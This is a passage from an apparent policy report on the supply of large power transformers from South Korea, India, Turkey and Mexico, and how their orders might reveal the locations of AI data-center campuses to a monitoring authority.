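Korean companies already publish some of that information much sooner. On September 15, 2026, Hyosung announced 386.5 billion won ($277 million) of transformer orders from two large US technology companies. Of that, 220 billion won was for 765 kV units and 166.5 billion won for 345 kV units. Lee reports that the transformers will go to new AI data centers in the northern and southern United States.

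This announcement would be unusually useful to an authority because it gives the transformers' purpose, which might not be clear from a utility's order. The voltage would also help narrow down the location, because a site that uses a 765 kV transformer has to connect to a line of that voltage. But Hyosung did not name the buyers or the sites, and reports of the announcement don't give the number of transformers or their MVA ratings.

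The value is a poor substitute for those ratings. Korean makers' shipments in 2023 averaged about $10,600 per MVA. At that price, $277 million would buy about 26,000 MVA, enough for 17 campuses of 1,000 MW. The true capacity is almost certainly much lower, because prices have risen and 765 kV units are especially hard to build, but we can't tell from the announcement how much lower.

Other recent announcements by Korean makers follow a similar pattern:

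| Maker and date | Equipment | Value (billion won) | Location given | Customer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HD Hyundai Electric, July 2026 | Power and distribution equipment for data centers | Up to 1,121 | United States | A large technology company |
| Hyosung, September 2026 | 765 kV and 345 kV transformers for AI data centers | 386.5 | Northern and southern United States | Two large US technology companies |
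| LS Electric, October 2026 | 38 kV switchgear and distribution transformers for a data center | 185.3 | Pennsylvania | None |
| LS Electric, October 2026 | Distribution equipment | 169 | North America | A large technology company |

The HD Hyundai Electric figure is the maximum value of a framework agreement with deliveries through 2028, according to Fazal's *Transformer Orders in 2026* (2026). The company has not said how much of it is for transformers. Such mixed orders may become more common. Data center customers increasingly want transformers and circuit breakers together with energy storage and voltage-stabilizing equipment, according to 홍 (2026), in *변압기만 팔아선 안 된다…AI 데이터센터가 바꾼 전력기기 수주전*. Such a package makes the purpose of an order easier to recognize, but makes it even harder to infer the size of the transformers from the total value.

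The KOSPI Market DisclosureRegulation, which the Korea Exchange applies to companies on its main market, governs Korean contract notices. The internal disclosure rules of LG, a Korean conglomerate, cite this regulation alongside the country's Capital Markets Act and define the information the regulation covers as matters that could affect investors' decisions. Companies are legally responsible for false or missing disclosures, and the exchange does not guarantee that a notice is true, according to its manual for the KOSDAQ market, *코스닥시장 공시·상장관리 해설* (2025). It is less certain that the regulation required Hyosung to announce the September orders. The company also had its own reasons to publicize them, since it was promoting a new data center team and had raised its target for the year's orders.

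A rule written for investors would be unreliable for finding data centers, because an order's importance to investors depends on the size of the company that receives it. Hyosung's 2025 sales were 5.97 trillion won, according to Gu (2026), so the September orders were worth about 6.5 percent of a year's sales. At 2023 prices, the five transformers for the 1,000 MW campus would be worth about 0.4 percent. Investors would have little reason to care about an order that small, and even less as Hyosung grew. An authority would have to learn about it from the company's own records, which would also show who ordered the transformers and where to deliver them.

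## India and Turkey: locally owned makers that are turning to export

Some locally owned makers in India and Turkey sold mostly at home until recently, so their exports could give foreign buyers new suppliers. South Korea's makers, by contrast, were already large exporters before the AI boom.

Turkey's Astor Enerji is the closest to being a new independent supplier. One Turkish family owns most of the company, which has built a transformer as large as 675 MVA and had about $1.3 billion of unfilled US orders in August 2026. Indian makers offer even larger units, but the one with the fullest public figures sells almost everything within India. Another Indian maker, CG Power, won a $99 million order for a US data center in January 2026.

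### India's local makers and foreign subsidiaries

Several established groups build transformers in India through subsidiaries, including Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy, GE Vernova and Toshiba. Their growth adds capacity but does not increase the number of groups that make transformers. Hitachi Energy's Indian company had a record order book in the July–September quarter of 2026, and its revenue rose 63.5 percent, according to Daily Kesari's *Hitachi Energy India Q2 Results*. Those figures cover all its equipment, not only transformers.

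The main independent suppliers are CG Power; Transformers and Rectifiers (India), known as TARIL; and Bharat Heavy Electricals Limited (BHEL), which the Indian government controls. Smaller listed firms include Atlanta Electricals and Danish Power. These are established companies. CG Power, for example, dates from 1937 and has belonged to the Murugappa Group, an Indian conglomerate, since 2020. The January order was CG Power's first for the global data center market.

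The larger firms offer more than a 1,000 MW campus needs. CG Power's range goes up to 1,500 MVA and 765 kV, according to its *CG breaks new ground with landmark ~₹900 Crore Power Transformers order* (2026). TARIL's includes single-phase units of up to 500 MVA and 1,200 kV, according to JM Financial Services, an Indian broker. Three single-phase units can replace one three-phase transformer, so three of TARIL's largest could carry 1,500 MVA. The companies may not have delivered units as large as those they advertise, but the campus needs only 300 MVA units at 230 kV, far below either company's limit.

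It is harder to tell what the smaller firms can build. On Transformers and Rectifiers (India)'s *Q4 FY '26 Conference Call* (2026), managing director Satyen Mamtora said that a plant designed for 400 kV can easily make 220 kV units, but a plant designed for 220 kV cannot make higher-voltage ones. Building height, cranes, winding machines and test equipment all limit what a plant can make. An analyst on the same call said that Atlanta had only recently reached 400 kV. A 230 kV transformer is close enough to the 220 kV class that voltage alone might not rule out a smaller maker, but crane capacity might, since a 300 MVA unit can weigh 170 tons.

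Stated capacity is a poor guide to how these firms compare. Atlanta had an annual capacity of 63,060 MVA at five sites in September 2025, according to the trade publication T&D India, while TARIL had about 40,000 MVA. Yet Atlanta's unfilled orders were worth 2,069 crore rupees (a crore is 10 million), compared with 5,472 crore at TARIL. Atlanta may have had more room for new orders, or its total may include many small transformers. Danish Power (2025) expected its expansions to bring it close to 11,000 MVA a year, and was also turning to exports.

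### How much Indian capacity is open to foreign buyers

TARIL is growing quickly. It made 33,763 MVA of transformers in the year to March 2026, 16 percent more than the year before, and expansions at two plants should raise its annual capacity from 40,000 to 75,000 MVA. A long monsoon delayed the first expansion, at Changodar. In October 2026 the company expected production there to begin around Diwali, in early November.

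Almost none of TARIL's output goes abroad. The company had aimed for exports to make up 25 percent of its order book by the fiscal year ending in March 2026, according to Quartr's *Transformers and Rectifiers (India) (532928) Q2 24/25 earnings summary*, but in April 2026 its chief financial officer described exports as "very minimal". Utilities accounted for about 55 percent of the order book, and engineering contractors for another 20 percent.

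Indian utilities are still placing orders. In August 2026 the state transmission company of Andhra Pradesh sent TARIL a letter of intent for what the company called a large order, according to Business Standard's *Transformers and Rectifiers rises after bagging 'large' order from APTRANSCO* (2026). The Power Grid Corporation, India's national transmission company, is also a customer, and has given TARIL a repair job that could lead to TARIL's approval as a maker of transformers for high-voltage direct-current lines. Mamtora named Hitachi, Siemens, GE and China's TBEA as the four major companies in that field. A data center's step-down units do not require direct-current transmission technology.

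By the end of September 2026, TARIL's unfilled orders had reached 7,237 crore rupees, according to Free Press Journal's *Transformers and Rectifiers (India) Standalone PAT Surges 338% To ₹75.06 Crore* (2026). That is about $800 million at 91 rupees to the dollar, the rate in CG Power's announcement. At TARIL's revenue per MVA in the year to March 2026, the orders would total roughly 102,000 MVA, or 16 months of work for the expanded plants at full capacity. TARIL expects to need 18 to 24 months to fill them and refuses orders for delivery more than 24 months ahead, so a foreign buyer would find few open production slots.

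TARIL's exports will probably stay small in the near term. They make up about 20 percent of the contracts it is bidding for. In October it was negotiating inquiries worth about 21,000 crore rupees, and it usually wins 10 to 15 percent of them. If exports make up the same share of those inquiries and TARIL wins them at its usual rate, they would bring in 420 to 630 crore rupees, or 6 to 9 percent of its current order book.

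Even a maker that exports little could fill a single hidden order. The 1,500 MVA for the 1,000 MW campus is only 4 percent of what TARIL made in the year to March 2026, and the company could fit that in by turning down one or two domestic contracts. An owner building in India would not need an exporter at all, and about a quarter of TARIL's order book already comes from private customers.

US prices also give Indian makers a reason to make room for US orders. TARIL's revenue came to about $7,800 per MVA of output. In April 2026 Astor agreed to supply a US company with nine transformers of between 150 and 286 MVA for $51.5 million, according to Astor Enerji's *January 1, 2026* (2026), its report on the first half of that year. The nine total between 1,486 and 2,438 MVA, so the price was between $21,000 and $35,000 per MVA. Shipping, import duties and different specifications may explain part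 of the gap.

That contract also suggests that prices have at least doubled since 2023. The five transformers for the 1,000 MW campus would cost $32 million to $52 million at the price Astor charged, compared with $16 million at 2023 import values.

### CG Power's order for a US data center

CG Power has confirmed reports that it will supply a US data center. On January 17, 2026, the company told India's stock exchanges that Tallgrass Integrated Logistics Solutions, a US company, had ordered power transformers worth about 900 crore rupees ($99.2 million) for "a large-scale data center project". It was CG Power's largest single order to date. CG Power will make the transformers in India and deliver them over 12 to 20 months.

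The order is large for India as well as for CG Power. India probably exported less than $207 million of transformers above 10 MVA in 2023, so this contract equals at least 48 percent of that year's exports. Buyers usually wait two to three years for power equipment, but CG Power agreed to start delivering within about a year. At least one Indian maker therefore had production slots for a foreign buyer despite the demand at home.

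The announcement does not give the number of transformers, their ratings, or the site. At the price per MVA in Astor's US contract, $99.2 million would buy roughly 2,900 to 4,700 MVA, enough for two or three campuses of 1,000 MW. The actual capacity could be higher if CG Power charged less, or lower if the order is for smaller units, which tend to cost more per MVA.

CG Power may have no record of where the transformers end up. The contract's delivery terms are "free alongside ship" at Mumbai, which means that CG Power brings the transformers to the quay and the buyer, Tallgrass, arranges the loading and the voyage. The maker of a large power transformer often has a plan for moving it to the site, but here Tallgrass would hold that information. Tallgrass may not be the data center's operator, since the announcement does not name the end user. An authority could learn from CG Power that a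 large data center was coming, but it would probably have to ask Tallgrass where.

### Astor's growth in Turkey

Astor, which now manufactures in Ankara, was founded in 1983 to make small distribution transformers. It obtained a test report for a 100 MVA, 154 kV unit in 2015, built a 400 kV transformer in 2018, and produced its first 675 MVA unit, for a power plant, in 2024. It has also made many transformers of suitable sizes. According to Astor Enerji's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it completed deliveries of 26 transformers to TEİAŞ, Turkey's state transmission company, in 2025. Seven of those were 250 MVA units, with more combined capacity than the campus order.

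No established group controls the company. Feridun Geçgel, the chairman, owns 37 percent of the shares but has 63 percent of the votes, because some shares carry five votes each. Enver Geçgel, the vice chairman, owns another 20 percent, and the rest of the shares trade publicly.

Astor plans to more than triple its capacity for power transformers, from 32,000 to 102,000 MVA a year, with a new plant in Ankara. That would exceed the combined 90,858 MVA that all four South Korean makers reported for 2023, although the Korean figure counts only units of 60 MVA or more and Astor's may include smaller ones. Astor expects the plant to start commercial production in early 2027 and to run at 60 percent of capacity that year and more than 80 percent in 2028, according to Fintables' *Astor Enerji Analist Toplantısı Notları (2026/06)* (2026), a summary of a meeting with analysts.

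The schedule looks optimistic. Astor's board approved the plant in January 2026, but the company had no building permit at the time of the annual report. Its neighboring switchgear factory took about 21 months to go from permit to production. At that pace, the transformer plant could not open before late 2027, even if it had received its permit the day the board approved it. The Turkish broker Tera Yatırım's *Kapasite artışındaki gecikmeler 2025'i sınırlıyor, 2026 ivmesi korunuyor* (2025) had already cut its revenue forecasts because an earlier expansion was running late.

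Revenue is a misleading measure of Astor's recent growth. It sold 14,144 MVA of power transformers in the first half of 2026, 53 percent more than a year earlier, but its dollar revenue from them fell from $147 million to $136 million. An authority that tracked supply by value would have missed this growth altogether, although it would have overestimated the growth in supply from South Korea.

### Astor's exports and US orders

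Exports rose from 22 percent of Astor's revenue in 2022 to 40 percent in 2025. In the first half of 2026 they were worth $185.6 million, or 45 percent of revenue. The company aims for more than 70 percent by 2028, and the export share for power transformers alone is already 67 percent. Europe bought 43 percent of Astor's exports in the first half of 2026, followed by the Middle East and North Africa with 18 percent, the rest of Africa with 14 percent, North America with 13 percent and the United Kingdom with 10 percent.

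Astor's unfilled orders come from a very different set of customers. They totaled $1.93 billion on August 14, 2026, and US buyers accounted for 67 percent of that. At the end of 2025, Astor had signed only $123 million of contracts with US companies.

Most of the increase came on March 24, 2026, when Astor signed contracts with four US companies for $768.9 million of transformers rated between 60 and 300 MVA, according to its notice on KAP (2026), Turkey's platform for company disclosures. Deliveries run from 2026 to the third quarter of 2028. At the price per MVA in the April contract, the orders would total 22,000 to 36,000 MVA, or 15 to 24 times the order for the 1,000 MW campus.

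Some of these transformers are probably for data centers, but Astor has not confirmed this for any particular contract. The best evidence comes from a €50 million contract that Trench Group signed in February 2026 to supply Astor with bushings, the insulated terminals on a transformer. Transformer Technology's *Trench Group and Astor Partner on Largest Contract* (2026) describes them as bushings for data center transformers and Astor as a supplier to data centers in North America. According to a later article in Transformer Technology, Astor has linked its growing US orders to investment in data centers and AI. In its notice of the March contracts, Astor did not name the buyers or say what the transformers are for.

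Turkish disclosure rules also allow companies to delay such news. Astor's board decided on December 17, 2025, to postpone disclosing its talks with one of the four buyers, and the public learned of them only after the contract was signed more than three months later. Astor Enerji's *Yeni İş İlişkisi* (2026), the April notice of the nine-transformer contract, identified the buyer only as a customer based abroad.

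Still, investor notices would be more likely to reveal a campus-sized order at Astor than at Hyosung, because Astor is smaller. An order of $32 million to $52 million would be 4 to 6 percent of Astor's 2025 revenue of $824 million, and the company has reported a winning bid in a TEİAŞ tender worth only about $8 million. An authority reading the notices would probably learn that such an order existed, but would need Astor's records to identify the buyer.

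Sales through intermediaries could leave gaps in those records. A third of Astor's domestic revenue in the first half of 2026 came from dealers, though they probably bought mainly smaller equipment. Feridun Geçgel owns half of a company in Senegal and 30 percent of one in Algeria that trade in transformers as foreign representatives. If a buyer ordered through a firm like these, Astor might know the specification but not the final customer.

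### Whether Astor has room for another buyer

Astor had no capacity left for 2026, but the new plant could give it a lot of capacity to sell in 2027 and 2028. The estimate below assumes that all the US orders are for power transformers at the April contract's price per MVA, and that Astor's other power transformer orders are at its average price for the first half of 2026.

| | MVA |
|---|---|
| Unfilled US orders | 37,000–61,000 |
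| Other unfilled orders for power transformers | 38,000 |
| Total unfilled orders | 75,000–99,000 |
| Output in 2027 and 2028 if the new plant opens on time | 162,000 |
| Output in 2027 and 2028 if it opens a year late | 106,000 |

If the plant opens on time, Astor would have at least 60,000 MVA still to sell over the two years, enough for 40 campuses of 1,000 MW. If it opens a year late, Astor would have between about 7,000 and 31,000 MVA left to sell, which is enough for four such campuses even at the low end.

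Some evidence suggests that Astor has less spare capacity than this. The US company that ordered nine transformers in April 2026 will not receive them until the first quarter of 2029. The company may not need them sooner, or Astor may have promised its earlier production slots to other customers. Demand in Turkey is also rising, as TEİAŞ has increased its investment budget from 39 billion lira in 2025 to 60 billion in 2026.

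### Other Turkish makers and the loss of sales in Ukraine

Astor cannot account for most of Turkey's exports. Its foreign sales of power transformers were about $91 million in the first half of 2026, or $182 million a year at that pace. Turkey exported $488 million of transformers above 10 MVA in 2023. The rest must have come from other local makers, such as BEST, and from foreign-owned plants, such as GE Vernova's in Gebze, near Istanbul. The split between local and foreign-owned makers matters because an authority with access to GE Vernova's order book would already see the Gebze plant's orders.

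Turkish makers also lost ground in Ukraine in early 2025, when Turkey's sales there fell and China took more than 80 percent of the market. The figures cover a broad customs category, so they may mostly reflect smaller equipment, and a few months of wartime purchases are weak evidence of a trend. In November 2025 Tera Yatırım still thought Astor might win tenders in Ukraine. But in August 2026 Ukraine was not among the five largest countries in Astor's order book, and the fifth, Spain, accounted for only 2 percent.

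The drop in sales may mean that Turkish makers struggle to match Chinese prices and do best where buyers avoid Chinese equipment, as many in the United States do. It does not mean that Turkey has less capacity to export. But if price is the reason, the growth of Turkish exports would matter less to an owner willing to buy from China, who already had a large supply to choose from.

### Indian and Turkish makers compared

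The table below lists the highest voltages and ratings that CG Power and TARIL offer, and the highest that Astor has clearly built. Capacity is in MVA per year and may include units below 60 MVA. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Maker | Owner | Top voltage and rating | Capacity | Export share of sales | Known data center orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG Power, India | Murugappa Group | 765 kV, 1,500 MVA | — | — | $99.2 million, United States |
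| TARIL, India | Listed Indian company | 1,200 kV, 500 MVA (single-phase) | 40,000, rising to 75,000 | "Very minimal" | — |
| BHEL, India | Indian government (majority) | — | — | — | — |
| Atlanta Electricals, India | Listed Indian company | 400 kV, rating — | 63,060 | — | — |
| Danish Power, India | Listed Indian company | — | About 11,000 after expansion | — | — |
| Indian subsidiaries of Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy, GE Vernova and Toshiba | Established groups | — | — | — | — |
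| Astor Enerji, Turkey | Geçgel family (majority) | 400 kV, 675 MVA | 32,000, rising to 102,000 | 45% | Probable US orders, none confirmed |
| BEST, Turkey | — | — | — | — | — |
| GE Vernova's Gebze plant, Turkey | Established group | — | — | — | — |

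## Mexico and other new plants: who owns them

A new transformer plant makes monitoring harder mainly when it belongs to a maker whose orders the authority was not already watching. That has hardly happened in North America. At least eight recent projects there add capacity for large power transformers. Independent suppliers own five of them, but all eight belong to companies that were already in the business. Most of the disclosed spending comes from established groups.

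In Mexico, ownership has become more concentrated. GE Vernova bought out its partner in Prolec GE, a leading maker there, in February 2026.

### Mexico's place in US supply

The United States imports most of its large power transformers. Imports came to 124,483 MVA in 2023, or 2.4 times what US producers shipped to domestic buyers, according to the U.S. International Trade Commission. Even at their full capacity of 66,174 MVA, US plants could have supplied only 38 percent of what buyers took that year. Imports rose from 67.5 percent of purchases in 2021 to 70.8 percent in 2023. Wood Mackenzie, an energy research firm, estimated that imports would supply 80 percent of US power transformers in 2025, though its category may include smaller units.

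Apart from South Korea, Mexico was the largest source of those imports in 2023, followed by the Netherlands and Brazil. In 2018, Mexican suppliers already had 39 percent of US imports of utility-grade transformers, compared with 23 percent for Korean suppliers, according to *GE and Siemens Mexican Operations Saved By Retained American Tariffs*, a note from the trade data company Panjiva.

South Korea has probably pulled ahead of Mexico since then. It sold the United States about $738 million of transformers rated 10 MVA or more in 2025, according to Transformers Magazine. Asia Business Daily's *Ultra-High Voltage Transformer Exports to U.S. Surpass 1 Trillion Won* gives a customs figure of $691 million. Mexico exported at most $493 million of such units to all countries in 2023, so its exports would have had to grow by at least 40 percent in two years to match even the lower figure.

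Canada, Mexico and South Korea are the largest foreign suppliers of high-power transformers for AI data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled*. The same article reports that imports from China rose from fewer than 1,500 units in 2022 to more than 8,000 in the first ten months of 2025. Most of those must be below 60 MVA, because 8,000 units of 60 MVA or more would total at least 480,000 MVA, almost three times what US buyers took from all sources in 2023.

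Some of the Chinese units are large, however, and data centers are the main buyers. US utilities have mostly avoided Chinese suppliers, while data centers have turned to them for units above 100 MVA to shorten the wait, according to Wood Mackenzie's *US executive order banning Chinese bulk-power equipment*. The executive order, issued in August 2026, could end this trade. It covers equipment from suppliers with ties to any of 24 countries, including China, but bars no transaction until the Department of Energy finds that the equipment poses a risk, according to *Trump Bans More Power Equipment*, a summary by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. Because coverage depends on the supplier's ties, a Chinese company might not avoid the order by building in Mexico.

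### Who owns the Mexican plants

For 30 years, Prolec GE was a joint venture between General Electric's power business and Xignux, a Mexican conglomerate. On February 2, 2026, GE Vernova (2026) announced that it had bought Xignux's half for $5.275 billion and that Prolec GE would sell under the GE Vernova name. Prolec GE has seven factories in the Americas, five of them in the United States. Its US sales company imports large power transformers, almost certainly from Mexico.

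The purchase reduced the number of separate owners without closing a plant. When a company with a market share of *a* percent buys one with *b* percent, the HHI rises by 2*ab*, because (*a* + *b*)² exceeds *a*² + *b*² by that amount. If GE Vernova's other plants had 8 percent of a market and Prolec GE had 6 percent, the index would rise by 96 points. The purchase also helps an authority in practice, because one company is now responsible for the whole order book, in which Xignux previously had a half share.

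| Maker in Mexico | Owner | Largest units | Independent supplier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolec GE | GE Vernova | Large power transformers | No |
| Hitachi Energy, Reynosa | Hitachi, Japan | Distribution transformers | No |
| Siemens Energy | Siemens Energy, Germany | — | No |
| Virginia Transformer, Chihuahua (two plants) | Virginia Transformer, United States | 100 MVA at the newer plant | Yes |
| WEG | WEG, Brazil | — | Yes |
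| IEM | Grupo Carso, Mexico | — | Yes |

Dashes mark missing figures. The sizes matter because a new, foreign-owned plant can still be irrelevant to a 1,000 MW campus. The $70 million factory that Hitachi (2024) announced for Reynosa makes small distribution transformers. US utilities add or replace 1.4 million to 2.4 million of these a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers*, so sales records for them would be of little use for finding a data center.

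The newer Chihuahua plant is a borderline case. It can build units of up to 100 MVA, but its four production lines for oil-filled transformers make a standard model of no more than 7 MVA, according to Virginia Transformer's *Overview VTCW-P2*. The plant's insulation rating is in the range that makers use for 230 kV units, so voltage would not rule the plant out. A 1,000 MW campus would need 12 units of 100 MVA, including a spare, instead of five units of 300 MVA. An owner could design a campus that way, but it would need more substation equipment and land.

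IEM and WEG are the other independents in Mexico. IEM is the only maker in the table under Mexican ownership.

### How tariffs affect where makers build

Until recently, trade rules gave Mexican plants an advantage in the US market. Under the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), a transformer with enough North American content entered duty-free. In August 2025 the US tariff rose from 10 to 15 percent on Korean goods and to 50 percent on Brazilian and Indian goods. EEPower's *Transformer Supply Chain Woes Persist as Energy Demand Grows* reported that the USMCA exemption made Mexican and Canadian suppliers more attractive to US buyers.

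Most of that advantage is gone for large transformers. In April 2026 President Trump used a law that allows tariffs on national security grounds to set a total duty of 15 percent on a list of machinery and power equipment. The White House's *Strengthening Actions Taken to Adjust Imports of Aluminum, Steel, and Copper* applies the duty to the full value of the product and to imports from any country with normal US trade relations. The list as amended in June, the White House's *Annex III* (2026), includes liquid-filled transformers above 10 MVA. The White House's *Further Adjusting the Tariff Regimes for Imports of Aluminum, Steel, and Copper* gave Mexico and Canada special treatment that month for mobile industrial machinery, but large transformers are in a different category.

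Another 10 percent tariff on Mexican goods followed in July 2026, but it should not add to the 15 percent tariff. It exempts goods that enter duty-free under the USMCA and goods already subject to the national security tariffs, as Rueda, Cordova Solis and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, explain in *Mexico Retains Preferential Access Under USMCA Despite New U.S. Forced Labor Tariffs*.

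The importer of a $3 million transformer therefore pays a $450,000 tariff whether it comes from Mexico or South Korea. The Mexican transformer's main remaining advantage is that it is not subject to an anti-dumping duty. At the rate PolicyRisk reported for Iljin in April 2025, that duty would cost the importer more than the tariff. Companies with plants in Mexico have an interest in keeping the Korean duty. Prolec GE's US arm argued for it before the U.S. International Trade Commission, according to Xignux's *Committed to the future of the industry*.

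The 15 percent rate ends on December 31, 2027, and a 25 percent rate replaces it. This already affects new orders, because the importer pays the rate in force when the transformer arrives. The average wait for a power transformer was 128 weeks in mid-2025, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025). With that wait, a $3 million unit ordered from Mexico in December 2026 would arrive around May 2029 and incur a duty of $750,000. A buyer could avoid the duty by ordering from a plant in Alabama or Virginia. Under the current rules, the rate on the Mexican unit would fall to 10 percent if at least 85 percent of its steel, copper and aluminum by weight came from the United States.

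Tariffs give makers more reason to build in the United States than in Mexico. But they have also created a Mexican business in transformer cores, because cores from Mexico and Canada avoided the steel tariff. Wood Mackenzie modeled a 20 MVA transformer built in the United States and priced it at $1.41 million with imported electrical steel and $1.36 million with an imported core. US imports of cores passed $40 million a month in 2025, compared with $10 million in 2018, according to EEPower. Mexican core factories add to US transformer output without adding to the number of companies that sell finished transformers.

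The trade in transformer cores also provides a small precedent for monitoring. In 2020 Mexico agreed to track exports of transformer cores and laminations made with steel from outside North America, and in return avoided US tariffs on more than $1.2 billion of exports, according to FreightWaves' *Mexico avoids tariffs on steel used in energy sector*. The tracking was meant to trace steel, so the data would not have identified the final buyers of transformers. But the agreement suggests that Mexico would collect data from this industry if access to the US market depended on it.

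### New and expanded plants in the United States and Canada

Foreign companies already owned much of US production in 2023. The U.S. International Trade Commission listed eight current US producers of large power transformers, and six had affiliates that also made these transformers abroad.

Two of the six are Korean. HD Hyundai Electric's $108 million plant in Montgomery, Alabama, opened in 2011, and the company aimed to raise its US production by 30 percent by 2026, according to Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*. Hyosung bought its plant in Memphis, Tennessee, from Mitsubishi Electric in February 2020 and began operating it the following month. The sale moved an order book from a Japanese multinational to an independent supplier without adding a factory. LS Electric has a site in Bastrop, Texas, mainly for switchgear and other distribution equipment.

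Both Korean-owned transformer plants are subject to US law, so a US authority could request their order records directly. It would not need to rely on the parent companies' reports, or on whether South Korea could compel those companies to report on a foreign plant.

The largest new US factory belongs to an established group. Hitachi (2025) announced that Hitachi Energy would spend $457 million on a power transformer plant in South Boston, Virginia, where it already makes large units. Production should begin in the second half of 2028, according to E&E News' *Hitachi Energy plans Virginia transformer factory*. Hitachi Energy is also spending 270 million Canadian dollars (about $195 million) to nearly triple its output of large units at Varennes, Quebec. Siemens Energy is building its first US plant for large power transformers in Charlotte, North Carolina, and expects to start production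 in early 2027.

Many of the other announced plants will not make large units. Power Magazine lists $340 million from Eaton for three-phase transformers in South Carolina, at least $70 million from ERMCO and $50 million from Central Moloney for distribution transformers, and $106 million from Hitachi Energy for components in Tennessee. Prolec GE is spending more than $300 million, partly on medium-sized units in North Carolina and on small ground-level ones in Louisiana and Mexico. Together with the Reynosa plant, these projects total about $936 million, more than the disclosed spending on large power transformers. Total announced investment in transformers is therefore a poor measure of the supply available to a large campus.

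One independent US maker, Pennsylvania Transformer, could be harder to monitor because its owner, Quanta Services, is a contractor that builds power lines and substations. If Quanta installs one of its own transformers at a customer's site, there may be no outside sale, so an authority could miss the transformer unless the reporting rule covers transfers within a company.

Expansion by an established group can also help an owner who is trying to hide a cluster and never orders from that group. As utilities get production slots at plants such as Hitachi Energy's, they will compete less for slots at independent makers, and the owner could take one of those. Wood Mackenzie put the US shortage of power transformers at 30 percent in 2025 and 15 percent in 2026, and expects it to shrink from 7,373 units in 2025 to 1,106 in 2030.

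### Independent makers in Europe, Brazil and the Gulf

SGB-SMIT, a German-Dutch group with a factory in Nijmegen, and Brazil's WEG are important independent suppliers to the United States. SGB-SMIT's US sales company imports large power transformers, according to the U.S. International Trade Commission. WEG imports them and also makes them in Missouri. Kolektor Etra, in Slovenia, is a smaller independent exporter.

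As in Mexico, a plant's location in Brazil or Croatia can be misleading about who owns it. Brazil also has a Hitachi Energy factory. Croatia was the next largest source of US imports after Brazil. Its best-known maker is Končar, but Končar's largest transformers come from a joint venture in which Siemens Energy has long held the majority. An authority with access to Siemens Energy's order book would probably see those orders too.

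The Gulf is still more important as a customer than as an exporter, but Saudi Arabia has its own manufacturers, such as Electrical Industries Company. If one of them supplied a Saudi data center, there would be no customs record of the finished transformer, so a monitoring authority would need the manufacturer or the Saudi government to report the order.

### How much of the new capacity is independent

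The table lists recent North American projects at plants that can build units of 60 MVA or more. Most companies do not publish how many MVA of capacity they are adding, so spending is the best available measure of each project's size.

| Project | Owner | Announced spending ($ million) | Independent supplier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Boston, Virginia | Hitachi Energy | 457 | No |
| Varennes, Quebec | Hitachi Energy | 195 | No |
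| Charlotte, North Carolina | Siemens Energy | 150 | No |
| Georgia | Virginia Transformer | 40 | Yes |
| Chihuahua, Mexico | Virginia Transformer | — | Yes |
| Montgomery, Alabama | HD Hyundai Electric | — | Yes |
| Memphis, Tennessee | Hyosung | — | Yes |
| Missouri | WEG | — | Yes |

Independent suppliers own five of the eight projects, or 63 percent. Their share of the disclosed spending is much lower:

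40 ÷ (457 + 195 + 150 + 40) ≈ 5 percent

That understates the independents' share because four of their projects have no figure in the table. If each of the four cost $150 million, as much as Siemens Energy's plant, the independents' share would be $640 million of $1,442 million, or about 44 percent. Independents probably account for most of the projects but less than half of the money.

Investment is also an imperfect guide to output, because expanding a working plant costs far less than building a new one. Virginia Transformer expects its $40 million investment to raise production in Georgia by 70 percent. The company puts its total capacity at 67,000 MVA, more than the commission's figure for all US producers of large power transformers, so its total must include smaller units, its Mexican plants or both.

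The eight projects add no new companies to the list an authority would have to cover. In 2023, Virginia Transformer, HD Hyundai Electric, Hyosung, WEG and Hitachi Energy were already making large power transformers in the United States, and Siemens Energy was importing them.

Of the independent manufacturers with published figures, Astor in Turkey and TARIL in India plan the largest additions, at 70,000 and 35,000 MVA of annual capacity. Their combined total is about 1.6 times what all US producers of large power transformers reported for 2023, although some of the new capacity may be for smaller units. Calculating the independents' worldwide share would require similar figures from the established groups, which usually announce their expansions in dollars.

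## How quickly a new maker becomes a real alternative

A transformer maker is a usable supplier for a particular buyer if it can build the needed rating, the buyer accepts it, and it has a free production slot. Even a maker with a large factory must meet all three conditions.

A firm starting with an empty site needs roughly four years to deliver its first large power transformer, and probably longer if the buyer is cautious. A firm that already makes them for other customers may need only a few months to win a new buyer's approval. CG Power and Astor both had working plants before their large US orders of 2026, so an authority watching only for new factories would have missed both firms.

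### From an empty site to a first delivery

A new plant takes about two and a half to three years to build. Siemens Energy announced its Charlotte plant in February 2024 and expects to start production in early 2027. Hitachi Energy will begin building a $528 million plant in Gallman, Mississippi, in late 2026 and expects to start production in 2029, according to *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029* (Kowalski, 2026). The IEA's figure of three to four years for a new factory applies to cable plants.

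Even an expensive new plant may not make transformers of the size a buyer wants. The Gallman plant will cost more than Hitachi Energy's South Boston project, but its largest units will be 160 MVA. A 1,000 MW campus would need eight of those instead of five 300 MVA units, counting one spare in each case.

Reusing a building does not necessarily save much time, because a transformer plant needs drying ovens and a high-power test laboratory. Siemens Energy is converting a gas turbine factory to make large power transformers, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply chain bottlenecks threaten US data centre power ambitions*. This is probably the Charlotte project, in which case the conversion will have taken about three years.

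Buying a transformer plant is much faster than building one. Hyosung was running Mitsubishi's Memphis plant about three months after announcing the purchase. But Mitsubishi, which had opened the plant only in 2013, was giving up the business, and few owners would have a reason to sell so quickly in today's market.

New workers do not raise output right away. US makers of large power transformers employed 37 percent more production workers in 2023 than in 2021 but produced only 3 percent more transformer capacity, according to the U.S. International Trade Commission. Output per 1,000 hours of work fell from 19.2 to 14.5 MVA. Late materials and harder designs may explain part of the drop. But eight of the ten makers reported limits on their production capacity, and all eight named their workforce as one. New plants can take several years to reach full production, according to *Solving the Gridlock*,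 a 2026 policy paper from the US energy research group RMI.

The maker then has to prove its designs. In a type test, engineers check one transformer, for example by measuring how hot it gets at full load, and the result counts for all later units of the same design. In a short-circuit test, they pass a very large current through the windings to see whether the magnetic forces bend them. Few laboratories can do this to a large unit, so buyers may accept calculations and test results from a smaller one. The tests are short compared with the years of construction, but the maker may have to rewind a transformer that fails.

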